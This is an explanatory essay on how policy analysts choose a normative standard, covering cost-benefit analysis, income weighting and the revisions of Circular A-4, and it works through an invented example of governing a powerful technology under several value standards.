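# Choosing a normative standard in policy analysis: assuming one standard or exploring a range

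## What a normative standard is and where it enters a policy analysis

Policy analysis compares the courses of action open to a government or other public body, usually for someone who has to choose among them. The analyst estimates each option's results, then judges which option is best. That judgment needs a normative standard, a rule that ranks policies by how good or right their results or procedures are. "Prefer whatever raises total income most" is a normative standard. So is "prefer whatever does most for the poorest", and so is "reject anything the government adopts in secret", which concerns procedure rather than results. People disagree about which standard is right, so an analyst who uses one takes a side, even if the final document never mentions the standard.

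The policy scholar David Weimer defined policy analysis as "the systematic comparison of alternative policies in terms of social values". Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, work from much the same idea and accept that no policy analysis is free of values. They ask analysts to be open about how they trade one value against another.

### Why facts alone do not yield a recommendation

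The philosopher David Hume complained in 1739 that moralists move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He is usually read as making a logical point, that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing a moral word from premises that contain none. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives this reading under the slogan "No-Ought-From-Is".

Linquiti (2024), in *Operationalizing Lasswell's call for clarification of value goals*, applies the distinction to this claim: it is outrageous that 5,000 homeless people live on the streets of Washington, and the government must act promptly. A count can check the number, but not whether the situation is outrageous or whether the government must act. To conclude from the number that the government must act, the speaker needs another premise, perhaps that a rich city owes its residents shelter. Someone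 who rejects that premise can accept the count and still oppose government action.

A writer can avoid choosing a normative standard by reporting only the facts, but deciding which facts deserve attention is still a judgment and not a finding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses, and makes no specific policy recommendations. It does describe a dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Evidence can help show how likely each mistake is, but which would be worse depends on what the government cares about. The report's scope also reflects a judgment about importance. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy,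 copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues have sensible reasons for this, since other bodies study the broader concerns.

Philosophers of science question how cleanly facts and values can be separated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* sets out several of their arguments. Hilary Putnam argued that some terms, such as "dangerous technology", describe and judge at the same time. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never removes all chance of error, so a scientist who accepts that a drug is safe must decide how much chance of error is tolerable, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas's work on dioxin challenges this reply. Experts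 disagreed about which tissue samples from exposed rats were cancerous, so the researchers had to choose how cautiously to classify them before they had any result to report.

These objections don't refute Hume's point, because none of them derives a recommendation from facts alone. They do mean that an analyst's factual estimates may contain value judgments, and that separating the two takes work. Linquiti seems right that the work is still worth doing, because people check factual claims against evidence and value claims against argument, and an analyst who confuses the two will use the wrong method.

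### An invented example

Suppose a government controls a powerful new technology and has four policies to choose from. It could release the technology openly now, release it secretly now, release it in stages and pay the public a dividend, or impose a moratorium. An analyst scores each policy from 0 to 10, where 10 is best, on three criteria. The scores are invented and don't describe any real technology.

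| Policy | Present income | Gains of the poorest | Safety of later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release now | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Secret release now | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Staged release with a public dividend | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 2 | 10 |

People in the country hold three normative standards, which differ in how much weight they put on each criterion.

| Standard | Weight on present income | Weight on gains of the poorest | Weight on safety of later generations |
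|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Poverty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Future | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

To score a policy under a standard, the analyst multiplies each of the policy's scores by the matching weight and adds up the products. Staged release under the poverty standard comes to

0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.4 + 5.6 + 0.6 = 7.6.

The weights in each row sum to 1, so the total also falls between 0 and 10.

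The table of policies roughly represents the facts and the table of weights the values, but the scores also depend on the analyst's decisions about how much income earns a 10 and how much safety earns a 10. Halving every safety score would change the totals exactly as halving the weight on safety would. Adding the weighted scores is also a choice, since it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Someone who thinks that no amount of income justifies endangering later generations would need a different kind of rule, such as a minimum safety score that every acceptable policy must reach.

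### Six things to disagree about

When two analysts compare the same four policies and recommend different ones, their reasoning must differ somewhere. Robert and Zeckhauser sort the possible differences into six categories. Three of them (scope, model and estimate) concern how the world works, and the other three (standing, criteria and weights) concern how to value what happens in it.

| Category | What the dispute is about | A case that Robert and Zeckhauser give | A version in the invented example |
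|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which part of the world the analyst tries to understand | Analyses of a US subsidy for replacing old cars left out the environmental cost of building new ones | Does the analysis cover how other countries would respond to a moratorium? |
| Model | Which mechanisms explain what happens | How human activity leads to particular changes in the climate | Does open release raise income by letting more firms copy the technology? |
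| Estimate | Which numbers go into the model | How strongly the supply of labor responds to wages | Does staging the release cost three points of present income, or one? |
| Standing | Whose interests count | Whether US health reform should count immigrants without legal status | Do poor people in other countries count among the poorest? |
| Criteria | Which features of the results count | Whether the size of the public sector matters in itself | Should secrecy count against a policy? |
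| Weights | How much each person or criterion counts relative to the others | Higher premiums for the young and healthy against wider coverage for the uninsured | Does safety deserve a weight of 0.1 or 0.8? |

Sorting disagreements by type is useful because the remedies differ. People who disagree about an estimate can collect data, but data won't settle a disagreement about standing, which they can only argue or bargain over. Robert and Zeckhauser expect weights to cause the most frequent disputes over values, because they think what people care about varies less than how they trade one concern against another. By that measure, the invented example is a mild case, since the three standards have the same standing and criteria and differ only in their weights.

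In practice the categories are hard to keep apart. Advocates also have a reason to blur them, because they know that values are hard to change and so may prefer to present a disagreement over values as one over models or data. Robert and Zeckhauser suggest a rough test. If the parties to a dispute over models struggle to name any evidence that would favor one side, they may really be disagreeing about values.

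A dispute over models of how the world works can also look like a dispute over values. In India in the third century BCE, King Ashoka built a kind of welfare state on ideas of peace and compassion, whereas Kautilya, an earlier strategist, had called material well-being the supreme goal. Kautilya ranked material well-being first because he thought spiritual good, which Ashoka also wanted, depended on it. They disagreed about means rather than ultimate values. Robert and Zeckhauser use the term "operational values" for commitments of this sort, which rest on deeper values plus a belief about how the world works. Such commitments matter most where evidence is thin. When nobody knows what a health reform will cost or achieve, people fall back on their general view of how large government should be, and for the time being they argue over values to settle a question that research could in principle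 answer.

### How much of the disagreement is about values

The choice of a normative standard matters more when policy disputes reflect differences in values as well as facts. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba 1998) found that economists' positions on policy usually followed their values more closely than their estimates of economic quantities. The economist Milton Friedman had thought in 1953 that differences over economic policy mostly reflected different predictions, and that better economics would shrink them. The 1998 survey asked 65 labor economists and 69 public-finance economists at 40 leading American research universities for their opinions on 13 policy proposals, their best estimates of relevant economic quantities, and their views on matters such as redistribution. At least three-quarters of the respondents took the same side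 on only one proposal, a 25-cent rise in the gasoline tax. The most striking figures, which Robert and Zeckhauser cite, concern the minimum wage. Values or political attitudes explained 50.7 percent of the variation in opinion about an increase, while beliefs about its effect on teenage employment explained 2.5 percent.

That survey dates from 1996 and covers a small profession. Robert and Zeckhauser also remark that one can often guess an economist's estimates from his politics, so the survey's correlations cannot show that values drive the policy views directly.

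Recent arguments about AI look quite different. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast into individual premises, then paired optimists with pessimists and identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk from AI, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the pair settled everything else) concerned causes, 25.7 percent concerned forecasts, and only 11.1 percent concerned what is desirable. For AI's effect on jobs, that last share was 6.7 percent. Values made up a third of all divergences about AI companionship, though there were too few interviews on that topic to rule out chance.

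The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Fuchs and colleagues asked what the government should do, whereas many of the podcast guests were arguing about what will happen, and such disputes naturally depend on causes and forecasts. Values mattered again when policy came up, for example in separate interviews with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the gains would spread without government help and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. Evidence could narrow the first dispute, but an analyst who wants to recommend anything to the government would still need a standard for weighing the average benefit against the harm to those who lose.

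### Values at every step of the analysis

Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise. Training in policy analysis does little to correct this. Linquiti reviewed six textbooks that graduate courses often use, each in at least its third edition. They teach roughly the same six-step procedure: define the problem, list alternative policies, choose criteria, project outcomes, weigh the trade-offs and report the results. Most of the books confine values largely to the choice of criteria, but Linquiti finds that values enter at all six steps.

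Defining a problem already requires a normative standard, because a problem is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. When listing alternatives, the analyst has to cut a long list down to a few, and never scores the rest. The invented example omits the option of releasing the technology only to hospitals, and the reader may not have noticed the omission. The choice of criteria is almost entirely a matter of values, because anything left out of the criteria has no effect on the outcome.

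Projecting outcomes can be purely factual when the criterion is the number of people still homeless after a housing program, but if the criterion is whether the program makes society fairer, the analyst first has to say what fairness is. At the trade-off step, an analyst may set out the pros and cons and leave the decision to the client, but recommending a policy requires weighing one criterion against another. A numerical method only makes the weights easier to see. Cost-benefit analysis also involves this weighing, because of the role it gives economic efficiency. When writing the report, analysts are tempted to dwell on the findings that support their conclusion because they want their work to have influence, and some textbooks even encourage them to tell a story.

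None of the six steps includes standing, although who has it can decide the result before the analysis begins. In Linquiti's example, a person born in El Paso, Texas, has standing in a study of effects on US citizens, but a person born four miles south in Juárez, Mexico, does not. Of the six textbooks, only the one by Carl Patton, David Sawicki and Jennifer Clark discusses standing at length.

All six books acknowledge that values matter. Deborah Stone's discusses equity, liberty and security at length. Eugene Bardach and Eric Patashnik spend a few pages on values and state that there are "no obvious or accepted ways to resolve philosophical differences of this type". Linquiti finds that none of the books teaches a method for handling values in the detail that a statistics textbook would offer. Students learn exactly which area under a demand curve is the consumer surplus, but for social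 equity they face more than a dozen competing definitions in the research literature. Linquiti grants that textbooks are only a proxy for what happens in classrooms, but analysts have to make decisions about values whether or not they were taught how.

Robert and Zeckhauser propose that every analysis describe its scope, model, estimates, standing, criteria and weights under separate headings, and then report how much the results change when those choices change. Readers could then see which standard the analyst had used, but the analyst would still have to decide which standard to use, or how many.

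### Ways to choose

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) faced this decision in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* when they wrote about governing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, a subject on which their readers' ideologies and interests differ widely. They write that one way to proceed is to argue that a particular standard is better than its rivals, and another is to assume a standard without argument and work out what follows. Both are single-standard analyses because the analyst judges every option by one standard. The same is true when an analyst uses a standard because a rule requires it.

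The analyst can also do a multi-standard analysis, repeating the exercise separately for each standard under consideration (the range). Bostrom and colleagues use a third method, directional analysis, which they call a "vector field" approach. They ask in which direction special circumstances should shift policy from each standard's starting point, and look for a pattern across standards.

Two more approaches combine the standards in a range. An analyst can keep only the conclusions that every standard supports and leave the remaining options unranked. Or the analyst can give each standard a credence, the probability that it is the correct one, and weight it by that probability. In the invented example, the analyst would assign a probability to the poverty standard being correct.

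## Assuming one standard

An analyst who judges every policy by one normative standard gets one ranking, and usually one winner. In the invented example, the winner depends on the standard. Open release wins under the income standard, with a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.4. Staged release wins under the poverty standard, with the score of 7.6 calculated earlier. A moratorium wins under the future standard, with a score of 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. Analysts who agree on every number in the table of policies could therefore give the government different recommendations without anyone making a mistake. How much each analyst is claiming depends on why they used their standard.

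### Argued, stipulated or required

Some analysts argue that their standard is correct. A defender of the poverty standard might say that extra income matters more to someone who is short of food than to someone choosing a second car, and conclude that the government ought to stage the release. That recommendation is unconditional, but it is only as good as the argument for the standard. The analyst has to answer people who hold the income and future standards, and has to explain why the gains of the poorest deserve a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5, which few moral arguments are precise enough to settle.

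Stipulating a standard is less demanding. The analyst claims only, for example, that if you hold the future standard, you should favor a moratorium. A reader who thinks that standard absurd can still check the arithmetic and agree with the claim. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom stipulates a standard that counts only the interests of people who already exist. The analyst must state the standard and apply it to every option in the same way, but doesn't have to defend it. However, readers tend to overlook the condition, and a minister who reads only the summary may believe that experts favor a moratorium. The choice of standard also steers attention. If an economist works out the implications of the income standard in paper after paper, readers will hear a great deal about income even if the economist never calls that standard correct.

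Many analysts have no choice, because a law, an employer or a professional convention fixes the standard. A civil servant who privately prefers the poverty standard may still have to report that open release wins. The civil servant's job is to follow the rule faithfully, and defending it is left to the people who wrote it. A court may not accept that division of labor. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi warns that an American agency cannot defend its discount rate (the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of benefits and costs for each year they lie in the future) merely by citing official guidance. The agency needs economic evidence that the rate is right.

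The best-known required standard is the one behind cost-benefit analysis. Since the early 1980s, the White House has required federal agencies to produce a formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations, according to *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026).

### How cost-benefit analysis values a policy

A cost-benefit analyst puts a dollar value on each effect of a policy, adds up the gains and subtracts the losses. The value of an effect is normally what the people who experience it would be willing to pay for it. For ordinary goods, market prices give evidence of this amount. For things that nobody sells directly, such as safety, analysts survey people or study related choices, like how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

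Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $110 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $11 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. Economists call the $11 million the value of a statistical life. *Circular A-4* (2023), which contains the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to agencies, gives $10 million to $12 million as the usual central range in 2022. The figure applies only to small risks across many people, and OMB cautions against reading it as the price of anyone's life.

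When an effect has not been given a dollar value, OMB suggests working out how large that value would have to be to change the answer. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million, leaving it $10 million short. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school a year. If the rule prevented all of those absences, it would break even at $50 per day, but if it prevented only a tenth of them, each day would have to be worth $500. Most people can sensibly judge whether a day is worth that much. An analyst who omits the absences has in effect valued them at zero. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, thought this a real problem. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023) mentions agencies that confused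 effects they could not price with unimportant ones.

The analyst then uses these values to apply a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If open release of the new technology earned a software company $10 million and cost translators $6 million, the company could pay the translators $6 million and keep $4 million, so the policy would pass. The test doesn't require the company to pay them anything, and the translators could reasonably object that a hypothetical payment doesn't help them. Economists accept this because almost every policy hurts someone, and a rule that required everyone to gain would block nearly all policies.

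### Why a dollar counts the same for everyone

When analysts add up these sums, they give a dollar the same weight whoever receives it, as Cordes (2026) notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The classic defense of this practice is the economist Arnold Harberger's *Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics* (1971). Two of the postulates concern measurement: in a competitive market, the price buyers would pay for a unit of something measures its value to buyers, and the price at which sellers would supply it measures its value to sellers. The third, the controversial one, is that analysts should normally add up benefits and costs without regard to who receives or bears them.

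Harberger granted that distribution might be the dominant factor in a decision, but he was concerned with what economists can offer as professionals. Highway engineers can check one another's work because they build to shared standards, and he wanted the same for economists. Economists had no agreed way of deciding whether a dollar is worth more to a farmer than to a lawyer, so they could not check one another's answers. He proposed counting every dollar equally as a convention, which an economist can follow without believing that a dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

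A convention of this kind is still a normative choice. OMB's 2023 guidance states that it is inaccurate to call the traditional total "unweighted". Any total needs weights, and the traditional one uses weights that make a dollar equally valuable to each person.

Critics object that this favors the rich, because what people are willing to pay depends on what they have. Suppose an airport could move a flight path from a rich suburb to a poor one. A thousand rich residents would pay $100 each for the quiet, and a thousand poor residents would pay $80 each to keep it. The move passes the test by $20,000. The poor residents offer less partly because they have less money, so the move would pass even if the noise bothered them more. A government that decided every such case this way would tend to put noise and waste near poor people.

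Defenders of the traditional total usually reply that governments should choose the policy with the largest net benefits and then redistribute through taxes and welfare payments. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known version of this argument in 1994. Suppose a regulation costs middle-income people $200 and gives poor people $100. If the government instead taxed the first group $100 and gave the money to the second, the poor would be just as well off and middle-income people would save $100. Taxes lead people to work less or hire lawyers to find deductions, but a regulation that shifts income from richer to poorer people also discourages work, and this one wastes $100 as well.

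This is good advice for a government that controls both regulation and taxes and intends to use both. It helps the residents under the new flight path less, because an aviation agency cannot raise their welfare payments and there is no commitment that the legislature will.

Leiserson describes a further difficulty: American agencies have had to apply the same test to the rules that redistribute money. Taxes and welfare payments are transfers, so if every dollar counts equally, one party's loss cancels the other's gain and only the paperwork is left to weigh. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, which it estimated would raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one part of that initiative, it identified only one material economic effect in its cost-benefit analysis, a $163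 million saving in compliance costs for businesses. It did not weigh the lost revenue against that saving. The size of that loss can't be inferred from these figures, because they cover different sets of measures.

Leiserson estimates that about half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023 mainly concerned transfers. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organization that studies inequality, gives the example of a 2019 proposal by the first Trump administration to restrict who could receive federal food assistance. The proposal's analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government, outside the main comparison of costs and benefits. An agency cannot easily appeal to redistribution elsewhere while using a test that gives redistribution no weight. This does not refute Kaplow and Shavell, because Congress can change taxes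 and benefits by statute without such an analysis.

### Weighting dollars by income

An analyst who does not want to leave distribution to the tax system can change how much a dollar counts. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains the principle simply: an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income. In 2023 OMB offered agencies a formula for it:

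w = (y / m)^(−ε)

Here w is the weight on a group's benefits and costs, y is the group's median income and m is the median income in the United States. The exponent ε, the elasticity of marginal utility, controls how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. OMB judged 1.4 a reasonable estimate of ε. The weight is 0.5^(−1.4), or about 2.64, for a group with half the median income and 2^(−1.4), or about 0.38, for a group with double the median. A dollar therefore counts roughly seven times as much in the poorer group as in the richer one.

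| Group's income relative to the median | Weight if ε = 0 | Weight if ε = 1 | Weight if ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 4 | 6.96 |
| One half | 1 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Four times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The column for ε = 0 is the traditional method, so the dispute over weights is about which exponent to use. In the flight path case, suppose the rich residents have double the median income and the poor residents half. Weighting reduces the rich residents' gain from $100,000 to about $38,000 and increases the poor residents' loss from $80,000 to about $211,000, so a net gain of $20,000 becomes a net loss of about $173,000.

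Supporters of the weights often present them as correcting a factual error. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calls ignoring the declining marginal utility of income a "clear empirical flaw." Viscusi accepts that an extra dollar generally means less to a person as they get richer, but he doubts that the evidence supports comparisons between people. Economists infer utility (a measure of how well off someone is) from choices, and doubling every number on a person's utility scale doesn't change the choices it predicts. Choices therefore cannot show whether a dollar does more for one person than for another.

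Viscusi seems right that evidence alone does not produce the weights. An analyst must also assume that people with equal incomes benefit about equally from an extra dollar, and that policy should maximize total well-being rather than total willingness to pay. Both assumptions are plausible, but the first goes beyond what choices can reveal and the second is a value judgment. Together they give a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one score for society. Viscusi complained that OMB's formula expressed the Biden administration's social welfare function and not society's. The complaint applies equally to counting every dollar the same, which American society never chose either. OMB's formula is also fairly moderate in its concern for the poor. It counts equal gains in well-being equally, whereas a prioritarian standard, which gives extra weight to benefits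 for the worse off, would call for steeper weights.

Traditional practice was never consistent. Agencies use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, even though poorer people would on average pay less for safety. Viscusi reports that the average value is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay. OMB cited the uniform value as evidence that income weighting had long been part of normal practice, but Viscusi concluded that poor people already receive a premium and that analysts should take it into account before adding another.

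OMB told agencies not to apply the new weights to risks of death, reasoning that a uniform value had already weighted them. That is exactly right only if willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall, which means an elasticity of 1.4. One American estimate that Viscusi lists is that high, but most are nearer 0.5 or 0.6. With those lower figures, an agency that weighted each person's own willingness to pay would value a poor person's life above a rich person's. OMB was probably wise to avoid that outcome by exempting lives from the weights, but the exemption is hard to derive from the formula.

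### Circular A-4, 2003 to 2026

OMB first issued Circular A-4 in 2003, telling agencies to calculate results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Agencies used it under presidents of both parties for two decades. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3 percent rate represents people's preference for having benefits sooner, and the 7 percent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. As Cordes recounts, OMB had originally recommended 10 percent and lowered its default to 7 percent in 1992. OMB also settled the question of standing in the 2003 Circular by telling agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States, and to report effects abroad separately.

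In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft revision with a single default rate of 1.7 percent, the optional income weights, and more room to count effects on foreigners. The final version of November 2023 raised the rate to 2 percent. OIRA presented the new rate as an update of the old method. OMB had based the 3 percent rate on the return on long-term government debt, and a common measure of that return had stayed below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003. OIRA dropped the 7 percent rate because it thought agencies now had better ways to account for risk and for effects on investment. The default fell gradually for effects in the distant future, reaching 1.1 percent for the years 2164 to 2172. A lower rate gives later benefits more weight, so these changes favored regulations with early costs and late benefits.

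OMB asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, the economist Glenn Blomquist, later compiled their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). He finds wide agreement that 1.7 percent was too low and implied more precision than anyone had. He also finds near consensus on a rate of about 3 percent, although the reviewers he quotes differ more than that suggests. Kenneth Gillingham and Viscusi both suggested a main rate of 2 percent, which OMB adopted. OIRA could also cite a comment from more than a hundred economists who supported a lower rate.

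The reviewers agreed more clearly on income weights. Eight of the nine wanted the traditional total to remain the primary estimate, including Gillingham, who strongly supported letting agencies report a weighted total beside it. The ninth, Christina Romer, did not address the point directly. Part of the concern was a lack of data on who bears a regulation's costs. If a regulation forces a manufacturer to cut carbon emissions, the manufacturer may pass the cost to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. Until analysts know which, they cannot tell whose income should set the weight. Joseph Aldy worried that readers could not tell from a single weighted total whether a rule helped the poorest tenth of households or simply produced large benefits overall.

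Cordes, another reviewer, thought that weighting gains and losses to different groups was "best left to decision-makers and the political process". He proposed reporting a regulation's total net benefits and then showing separately how they are distributed across groups. This is more modest than giving a minister one weighted number, but a minister who reads only the total will unknowingly accept equal weights.

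Blomquist's conclusion that OMB ignored the reviewers is a little harsh. OMB raised the discount rate and, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) found in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, added a warning against treating a weighted estimate as primary when it is less informative than the traditional estimate. But agencies could still choose which estimate to treat as primary, as long as they published both.

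The 2023 Circular governed proposed rules for less than a year. According to Febrizio and colleagues, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most remaining final rules only from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the order's instruction to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 version, and reports a legal objection under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB carried out the order in February.

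In February 2026 Cordes wrote that the 2003 Circular was again the guiding document. By the autumn, some critics were questioning how many kinds of rule should need a cost-benefit analysis. Presidents had exempted tax regulations from OIRA review for most of the previous four decades, but Trump removed the exemption in both of his terms. In October Leiserson proposed restoring it and adding similar exemptions for Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, the health insurance marketplaces and food assistance. Agencies would still publish an analysis of these rules but would choose a suitable form for it. On November 21 Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant had made the case again in a legal journal.

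### When one standard is worth using

A single standard gives a decision-maker a definite answer, which matters when a minister has only a week to decide. It also makes results comparable when many analysts use it. If a transport agency and an environmental agency put the same value on a statistical life, a government can see which of them saves more lives for its money. Cordes thought regulatory analysis would become chaotic if every agency did it differently. Viscusi wanted agencies to keep reporting results at a 3 percent discount rate, partly so people could compare new rules with old ones.

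Fixing the standard also makes it harder to pick one because it gives the desired answer. In the example, officials who wanted to release the new technology at once could see that the income standard supports doing so, then write a report that seems sincere about the importance of income. A rule that named the standard in advance would prevent this. OMB gave up some of that protection in 2023 by making the weights optional, though it kept some by also requiring the traditional estimate. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who supported weights as an occasional supplement, found the draft's wording on them "unduly permissive". Blomquist feared that analysts with this much freedom would use it to support their agencies' positions.

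Only a required standard reliably makes analyses comparable and imposes this kind of discipline. An analyst who argues for a standard or stipulates one gets a definite answer, but can choose a different standard next time.

The drawback of requiring a standard is that people stop seeing it as a choice. The 2019 food assistance analysis never stated that a dollar is worth the same to a hungry family as to the Treasury, but the layout of its accounts implied it. An analyst who argues for a standard has to state such an assumption in the text, where readers can object to it.

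Assuming one standard also makes an analysis less useful to people who reject that standard. Someone who holds the future standard learns very little from being told that open release scores 8.4. They can't tell from the score how much safety the policy gives up, or whether another policy would give up less. Such a reader can dismiss the whole analysis, including the factual parts that took most of the work.

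A required standard also lasts only as long as governments choose to keep it. Dudley (2023), a former head of OIRA, warned during the consultation that the Circular would stay accepted and stable only if OMB kept to widely accepted principles. Viscusi predicted that neither a Republican administration nor a centrist Democratic one would keep the weights. The rescission fits both warnings, but it is weak evidence about the weights because Trump's order revoked the entire document, including the fuller reporting of effects on different groups that Viscusi had praised. Viscusi also thought that any Republican administration would probably have revoked a revision that made it easier for regulations to pass. A later administration could bring the weights back. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* already argues that many agencies could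 apply them and that they would correct a bias against people with low incomes.

The 2003 Circular's long life suggests that broad agreement among economists helps a standard survive, but it is weaker evidence that the standard is right. The 3 percent rate stayed in force for twenty years while the market return that had justified it fell, and the rate is in force again now.

Romer suggested a way to keep an official standard and still serve people who reject it. She asked agencies to publish each regulation's benefits and costs year by year, and to break them down by income group before applying any weights. A reader who disagreed with the official discount rate, or with weighting dollars equally across income groups, could then redo the calculation. In the invented example, this would mean printing the table of policies beside the 8.4, so that a reader who holds the poverty standard could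 work out that staged release is better.

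## Repeating the analysis under several standards

Printing the table of policies lets readers who reject the official standard redo the calculation, but few will have time. In a multi-standard analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation for them under each standard in the range and reports every result.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses which standards to include, a choice that is itself open to dispute, and then turns each standard into criteria and weights. A standard usually starts out as a sentence such as "prefer whatever does most for the poorest", so the analyst has to decide who counts as poorest and how much income their gains are worth. In the invented example, the poverty standard gives a weight of 0.7 to the gains of the poorest and 0.2 to present income, so one point for the poorest is worth 3.5 points of income. Stating this exchange rate helps the analyst check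 the weights. If people who favor the poverty standard would refuse to give up three points of income for one point for the poorest, the weights misstate their view.

The analyst then runs the calculation once for each standard, using the same table of policies. If staging the release reduced income by one point in one run and three in another, nobody could tell whether the recommendations differed because of values or estimates.

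| Policy | Score under the income standard | Score under the poverty standard | Score under the future standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release now | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Secret release now | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Staged release with a public dividend | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Moratorium | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The results are three conditional recommendations, one for each standard. For example, open release is recommended if the reader holds the income standard. Each recommendation is no stronger than one from an analysis that stipulates a single standard, but presenting them together makes it much harder to overlook that each depends on its standard. Readers can also see how much they would give up by accepting a policy other than their first choice. Under the income standard, staged release scores only 1.4 points below open release, whereas a moratorium scores 7.2 points below it.

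### A map of every set of weights

Many people hold none of these three standards. Someone might put a weight of 0.5 on present income, 0.3 on the poorest and 0.2 on the safety of later generations. With only three criteria, the analyst can cover every such combination by drawing a triangle. Each corner represents putting all the weight on one criterion, the center represents equal weights, and every other combination that sums to 1 has its own point. The analyst then works out which policy ranks highest at each point.

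Let I, P and F be the weights on present income, the gains of the poorest and the safety of later generations. Open release beats staged release when

10I + 3P + F > 7I + 8P + 6F,

which simplifies to 3I > 5(P + F). Because the weights sum to 1, P + F equals 1 − I, so the condition becomes 8I > 5. Open release therefore beats staged release only if income gets more than 5/8 of the weight. How people divide the rest makes no difference, because staged release leads by five points on both of the other criteria.

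A moratorium beats staged release when

2P + 10F > 7I + 8P + 6F,

or 4F > 7I + 6P. In words, four times the weight on the future must exceed seven times the weight on income plus six times the weight on the poorest. Those multipliers are the gaps between the two policies' scores on each criterion.

| Policy | Where it wins | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release with a public dividend | Everywhere else | 71% |
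| Moratorium | 4F > 7I + 6P | 15% |
| Open release now | I > 5/8 | 14% |
| Secret release now | Nowhere | 0% |

The two conditions each cut off a corner of the map, and the shares come from the areas of those corners. The open-release corner is a triangle with sides 3/8 as long as the whole map's, so it covers (3/8)², or about 14 percent of the map. The moratorium's corner extends 4/11 of the way along one side and 2/5 of the way along another, so it covers 4/11 × 2/5, or about 15 percent. Secret release wins nowhere because it scores no higher than open release on any criterion.

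The map also shows which disagreements affect the choice of policy. The income standard gives income a weight of 0.8, but open release would still win at 0.7, so two people who disagree only about which of those weights is right would choose the same policy. The borders on the map also depend on the facts. If staging the release left present income at 6 instead of 7, open release would beat it whenever income got more than 5/9 of the weight.

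The 71 percent doesn't measure the chance that staged release is right. It doesn't measure public support either, because real people's weights may cluster in one corner. The percentages also depend on how the analyst scaled the scores. Halving every safety score doesn't change the facts, but it shrinks the moratorium's share to about 6 percent and raises open release's to about 20. The borders are still useful after rescaling, because they shift only to reflect the new meaning of the weights. The sizes of the areas are meaningful only for a given scaling, so an analyst should probably report them only alongside the scales.

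### Multicriteria mapping

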